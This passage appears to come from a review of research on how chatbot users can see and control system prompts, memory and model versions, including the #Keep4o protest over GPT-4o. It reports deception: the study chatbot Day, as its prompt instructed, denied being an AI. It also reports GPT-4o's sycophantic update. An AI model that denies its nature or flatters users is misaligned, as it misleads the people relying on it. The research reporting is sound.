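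Most participants accepted security (73%) and misuse (57%) as valid arguments against publishing prompts. They may have thought other reasons outweighed these risks, or wanted something less than the full text. When asked what they would like to see, participants chose the complete prompt most often (27%), just ahead of a summary (23%). One of the paper's tables treats the 27% as a share of participants, but it seems to be a share of all choices, since each person could choose a format for several moments of use. The full text received 47% of the choices for the settings page, while a summary received 39% for the start of a new chat.

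Participants also chose how much influence they wanted over the prompt.

| Preferred influence over the system prompt | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Set preferences without writing the prompt | 20% |
| Choose between preset options | 15% |
| Let the prompt adapt automatically | 14% |
| Edit it without restriction | 8% |
| Some other form of influence | 22% |
| Know how it is designed, but not change it | 8% |
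| None | 13% |

Neumann and colleagues report that 79% wanted some form of control, the sum of the first five rows. That total includes the 15 people who wanted the prompt to adapt automatically, which would personalise the chatbot but leave the decisions to software. Only nine people wanted unrestricted editing. One participant said, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI", and others worried that people would use full control to remove safeguards.

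These participants probably knew more about AI than most people do. Of them, 44% used it at least daily, and only 12% had been completely unaware that system prompts exist, whereas most of the Facebook users in the 2015 study hadn't known about the news feed's algorithm. The survey also had participants think about the benefits and risks of system prompts for some time before asking whether they wanted to see them, which may have created some of the interest it measured.

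The wording may also have affected the answers. On average, people agreed with 5.1 of ten reasons for wanting transparency and 1.6 of ten reasons against. But one of the reasons against was that prompts "might highlight inconsistencies I'd rather not think about", which few people would admit to.

Saying yes to a control in a survey takes less effort than using one. In Hsu and colleagues' first experiment with feeds, fewer than a third of the people who had a slider or button used it. Neumann and colleagues also cite research that most users never change default settings. The 79% is therefore probably a better measure of how many people dislike having no say than of how many would open a settings page.

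### A display built from a model's activations

Even users who read the whole system prompt might not be able to predict the chatbot's behaviour, because models don't reliably follow their prompts. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) describe a display meant to show people who write a system prompt for their own chatbot what that prompt does inside the model.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. These numbers are called activations. Earlier research had found that traits such as humour or formality correspond roughly to directions in the space of possible activations. Karny and colleagues looked for the direction for empathy, and for seven other traits, in four steps:

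1. A language model wrote five pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one prompt asked for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a friend losing their job.
2. Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, responded to every situation under each of the ten prompts. This produced 400 responses, and the researchers stored the activations behind them.
3. A third model graded the responses for empathy, and the researchers kept only those that matched their prompt.
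4. The researchers averaged the activations for the compassionate responses and subtracted the average for the detached ones. The result is a list of numbers, b, called a persona vector.

When a user submits a new prompt, the software takes the activations at the end of the prompt, a, and calculates a score:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a · b means multiplying each number in a by the matching number in b and adding the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. With lists of only two numbers, such as a = (3, 4) and b = (0, 2), the score would be (3 × 0 + 4 × 2) / 2 = 4. A high score means the prompt has pushed the activations far toward empathy, and a negative score means it has pushed them toward detachment.

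The software then divides each score by the most extreme value that deliberately extreme prompts produced, so every trait runs from −1 to 1. The user sees a wheel with a wedge for each trait and its opposite, such as "sycophantic" and "honest". Longer wedges mean stronger traits. The inner ring is green for desirable traits, red for harmful ones and grey for the rest.

To check the scores, the researchers had a model write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels. The level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (making things up). The display is therefore less reliable for two of the traits users most need to know about.

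Eighty Americans then each wrote a prompt for an emotional support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. After that, 42 of them saw the wheel and 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could rewrite the prompt at any time.

Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse; a sixteenth, "toxic", was never detected. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and less serious. Still, on every trait analysed, participants who predicted higher levels tended to have chatbots that scored higher.

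"Misjudged" here means that participants' predictions differed from the software's scores. Nobody rated what the chatbots actually said to them. A full score means that a prompt is as extreme as those written to be extreme. Participants couldn't have known this, so some overestimates may reflect a different idea of what "very empathetic" means. Participants also gave one rating on a scale between two opposites, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting it to match the scores may have made their predictions look more extreme than they were.

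| Average per person | Without the wheel | With the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards, out of 7 | 5.13 | 5.60 |
| Felt they had got the character they wanted, out of 7 | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Versions of the prompt | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.1 | 8.2 |

Of ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, only trust after the chat differed significantly between the groups, and it barely passed the usual threshold, so the difference could easily be chance. The group with the wheel had also started out slightly more trusting, though not significantly so, and the change in trust from before the chat to afterwards didn't differ between the groups. The wheel didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups ended up with similar chatbots.

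People still liked the wheel, rating its helpfulness 6.0 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.1. If the wheel did raise trust, that isn't clearly an improvement, because nothing suggests that the chatbots deserved more trust or that people trusted the better ones more. In Springer and Whittaker's E-meter experiment, by contrast, coloured words made people doubt a system they had overrated.

The test may also have been too short and too easy. Most sensible prompts produce an acceptable supportive chatbot, and people in both groups hardly revised theirs, averaging about 1.6 versions. One participant's comment suggests that in a harder case the wheel might warn people when a prompt has failed. They had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, the wheel indicated that the prompt hadn't achieved this, and the chatbot then gave them false information.

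### What a model assumes about its user

A model can also make assumptions about the user that nobody wrote into a prompt. Suppose the parent asking about ibuprofen writes short messages full of slang, and the model responds as if she were a teenager. She could read every instruction from Anthropic and not find the cause.

Karny and colleagues describe a 2024 dashboard that shows users this kind of assumption. Its designers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to identify a particular fact from a model's activations, to detect what the model had inferred about the user's demographics. Users could see these inferences and change them, which altered the activations. Karny and colleagues report that the dashboard improved transparency and the user experience.

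It is the closest thing in generative AI to EluciDebug, the email sorter with editable explanations. The parent could correct her age without guessing which words had given the wrong impression, whereas people can change the result shown on Karny's wheel only by rewriting their prompt.

Both tools need access to a model's activations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give ordinary chatbot users this access, so only the companies could add the tools to their products. Probes also need a lot of data to train, and changing activations too much makes a model less capable.

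### A chatbot explained after a month

People who have used a chatbot for weeks have more at stake when they learn how it works. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day, and 22 adults chatted with it for about a month on average. Participants had to chat for 40 minutes in total but averaged 3.4 hours.

At the start of each session, one language model read the person's whole history with Day and wrote a profile of them, advice on how to talk to them, a list of relevant memories and goals for the conversation. A second model used these notes to write Day's messages. Day's system prompt also gave it one of two strategies. With one, it kept asking about the same subject even when people tried to avoid it. The other told it to get bored and change the subject.

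The researchers switched strategies for everyone on 22 July and back again on 22 August, and 18 participants talked to Day under both without knowing why it had changed. To participants, the first version seemed pushy and the second spontaneous, as if it had "a mind of its own". Like the Facebook users who blamed their friends when posts went missing, they explained the behaviour by a cause they could imagine, Day's personality.

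Afterwards, each person had an interview in three stages:

1. For 20 minutes, they went through their own conversations and picked out whatever seemed interesting or odd.
2. For 10 minutes, they read anonymous extracts from other people's conversations with Day.
3. For at least 10 minutes, they saw Day's profile of them, its notes on how to talk to them, its memories and its goals.

The second stage gave people a comparison, which chatbot users normally lack. Some began to suspect that responses they had taken as personal were part of a general pattern. In the third stage, some felt empowered, while others were disenchanted by seeing how the chatbot was controlled. Twelve of the 22 then wanted to set limits, for example by telling Day not to dig so deep when they were tired.

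Everyone went through the same stages in the same order, so the wish for limits may have come from the reveal, from rereading the transcripts, or from a month of Day's questions. Because the reveal came after the chatting had ended, the study can't show whether people who know a chatbot's goals behave differently or get more out of it. Most participants were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts.

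Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design", in which a chatbot explains its goals, memory and limits when the user asks. This would let people enjoy a companion without constant reminders that it is software. Like Springer and Whittaker's progressive disclosure, it helps only people who think to ask. It also depends on getting a true answer. The system prompt told Day to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it denied being one. (The consent form had said that they would be talking to an AI.)

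### Controlling what a chatbot remembers

Users already have more control over stored memory than over any other part of the configuration, though perhaps less than they think. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in commercial AI agents, distinguishes memory that users can view from internal memory that may stay hidden. It also distinguishes information that users ask an agent to remember from information the agent saves unprompted.

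ChatGPT seems to save nearly all memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that 96% of the entries in participants' saved memories arose without a detectable command from the user. The researchers searched for explicit phrases, so they will have missed some indirect requests, but probably not enough to change the overall finding. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may save useful details unprompted.

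Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told a chatbot something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the shared information into 15 categories, including health, money, negative self-image, conflicts with other people and taboo activities. Context matters as much as the category. For example, someone may be happy for a chatbot to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

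People described long lists of memories that were hard to search, and some had done nothing because they didn't know what would work. Others had deleted the information or told the chatbot to forget it, but still doubted that it was "truly gone".

Existing memory controls have gaps. Users can turn memory off, but they then also lose everything they would like to keep. They can delete single entries, if they can find them. They can also start a temporary chat, but this helps only if they know beforehand that they will say something sensitive. Some people in the survey had been drunk, distressed or short of sleep when they said too much.

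Xu and colleagues' tool, FENCE, instead applies rules that users set in advance. Users review the 15 categories once, all selected by default, and a language model checks each later message against their choices. If a message matches, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and, unless the user intervenes, deletes it after 24 hours. The chatbot can still use the information during that conversation.

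Fifteen people tried FENCE and a version that only let them view and delete memories afterwards. They used the same invented situation in both, based on something they had once wanted a chatbot to forget. They found FENCE more usable and trustworthy, and said they had a much clearer idea of what it would remember and why. They valued making one decision in advance instead of dealing with each disclosure separately.

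This is a real comparison of memory controls, but it was small and the conditions favoured FENCE. All 15 participants had already had the problem that FENCE is meant to solve, and the sessions lasted about an hour. Participants also could not check whether a conversation was really "kept out of the AI's memory", so the same message with no protection behind it might have earned similar ratings, as placebo sliders sometimes have. One drawback of the rules is that they apply to whole conversations, so a long discussion of a kitchen renovation would disappear from memory if the user mentioned a debt in the middle.

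Deleting a memory properly is harder than removing a line from a list. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about three bicycles and later reports buying a fourth. If the user then asks it to forget the purchase, deleting their message isn't enough, because the assistant's reply repeated the new total. The memory that a model computes from a conversation is also separate from the text on the screen, so a test has to check both the stored memory and the assistant's answers about bicycles.

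In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who made their own supportive chatbots, one participant suggested blocking certain memories and reactivating them later instead of deleting them permanently. The participant's reason was that what people want to be reminded of changes with their emotional state.

### Keeping GPT-4o

Users can set rules for memory, but they can't stop the company from replacing the model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT and, without warning, removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which had been the default since May 2024. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who complained that their workflows had broken, others who suspected that ChatGPT's new automatic model selection was sending their questions to cheaper models, and others who felt they had lost a friend.

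Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake. OpenAI restored GPT-4o, and Altman promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering.

The users' victory was incomplete. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT rerouted emotional conversations regardless of which model the user had selected. People who used GPT-4o for emotional support were probably the most likely to be affected. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice.

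The protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o on X. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user who had named their chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

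Lai suspected that the loss of choice had turned individual disappointment into a collective protest. To test this, Lai used lists of words and phrases to find posts about losing a choice, posts with the language of rights, such as "consent" or "user control", and posts with the language of grief and betrayal. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% used rights language, compared with 14.9% of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in their use of grief and betrayal language.

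Lai also graded how strongly posts described the loss.

| How posts described losing the choice | Posts | Used rights language |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Explicitly, such as "can't choose" | 41 | 14.6% |
| As coercion, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% |

The jump in the last row is the most striking result, but it rests on 16 of 31 posts, and Lai calls it suggestive. Lai kept the lists for coercion and rights language separate to avoid circular results, but the published examples include "removed without consent" as a sign of coercion and "consent" as a sign of rights language. If the software matched both, it would count one phrase twice, specifically in the group in the last row.

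The lists also missed about nine in ten of the posts that human readers had marked as mentioning lost choice, so most such posts ended up in the comparison group. Ten accounts wrote 28% of all the posts, and posts by the same person aren't independent evidence, so the results look more certain than they are. The human coding supports a more modest conclusion, that many people objected to how OpenAI had made the change as well as to the new model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

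Wu's study is much larger. It used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort 61,846 original posts under the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Besides access, people argued about how the model had changed while it was still available, whether its successors were adequate substitutes and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Wu concludes that a technically newer version doesn't necessarily replace the old one for its users. We can't tell from either study how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users at the time, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post under #Keep4o.

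Besides simplifying its menu, OpenAI had another reason to withdraw GPT-4o. It said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update had been very sycophantic. An OpenAI employee posted that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned, meaning that its behaviour didn't match its makers' intentions well enough, and hoped for its end. On this view, some of the users most determined to keep the model may have been among those it was worst for. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI first removed it without warning, and it has little bearing on someone who had built a design business around the model.

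Lai borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when dissatisfied customers leave, and voice, when they stay and complain. People who think of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o can't take it to a competitor, so they have only voice. Lai suggests that companies create ways out, such as archives, optional access to old models, or a way to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

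### Notice, version choice, undo and appeal

The GPT-4o dispute involved four things that users of a chatbot might reasonably ask for.

| Control | What it could mean for a chatbot | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Users learn before a change what will be different and when | Survey answers, and GPT-4o's two removals |
| Version choice | Users can stay with an older model or configuration for a stated period | GPT-4o's return |
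| Undo | Users can reverse a setting, a stored memory or an update | The trial of FENCE |
| Appeal | Someone with authority reconsiders a refusal, a rerouting or a retirement | Public protest |

Of this evidence, only FENCE comes from a controlled comparison, and it covers one kind of undo. OpenAI removed GPT-4o once without notice and once with two weeks' notice, but comparing the two removals doesn't isolate the effect of notice, because by the second, in February, users had had six months to try the alternatives. Platformer said people should have at least several months to move from one model to another. Anthropic gave about two months' notice before shutting off its Claude 3 models in 2025, and some 200 people still held a mock funeral for them in San Francisco. Notice gives people time to adapt their work, but they may still dislike the replacement.

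In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 55% of those who answered the question wanted information about system prompts when a system is updated. They propose a short summary of a prompt's priorities, with the full text available in the settings. But companies change prompts often, and people notified of every edit may soon dismiss all the notices, just as Claude Code users approve nearly every command.

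Letting users choose a version takes more than a menu of model names, since GPT-4o changed several times while keeping its name. Through OpenAI's API, developers can select a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o, but the most recent one is from November 2024, and OpenAI hasn't provided one for the later model that many ChatGPT users wanted back. To give people the same chatbot as before, a company would have to preserve the system prompt, memory features and routing rules along with the model. It would also have to decide what to do about known faults. It shouldn't have to keep a sycophantic update available for the sake of consistency, and Platformer exempts models that risk catastrophic harm from its advice.

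Undo in a chatbot lets a user delete a memory or return to an old setting, but it can't reverse a decision the user made based on a bad answer.

None of the studies above tested an appeal. The #Keep4o protesters improvised one, and 231 of the 598 replies in Lai's collection went to Altman's personal account. He had the power to reverse the decision, but the appeal worked only because thousands of people objected at once. The parent who asks about ibuprofen and isn't given a dose is on her own. For her, an appeal might be a button that sends the refusal to a reviewer, who could correct the instruction if it was too broad and tell her the result. She would need the answer that evening, so a useful process would probably begin with a second, automatic check and involve a person only if that failed.

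A reviewer would also need to know what produced the answer. Neumann and colleagues recommend that companies treat system prompts as versioned documents, with a record of what changed, when, why and who approved it. If the company attached the prompt's version number and the model's name to each answer, the parent could report which configuration produced the dose she was given on Tuesday and which produced the refusal on Wednesday.
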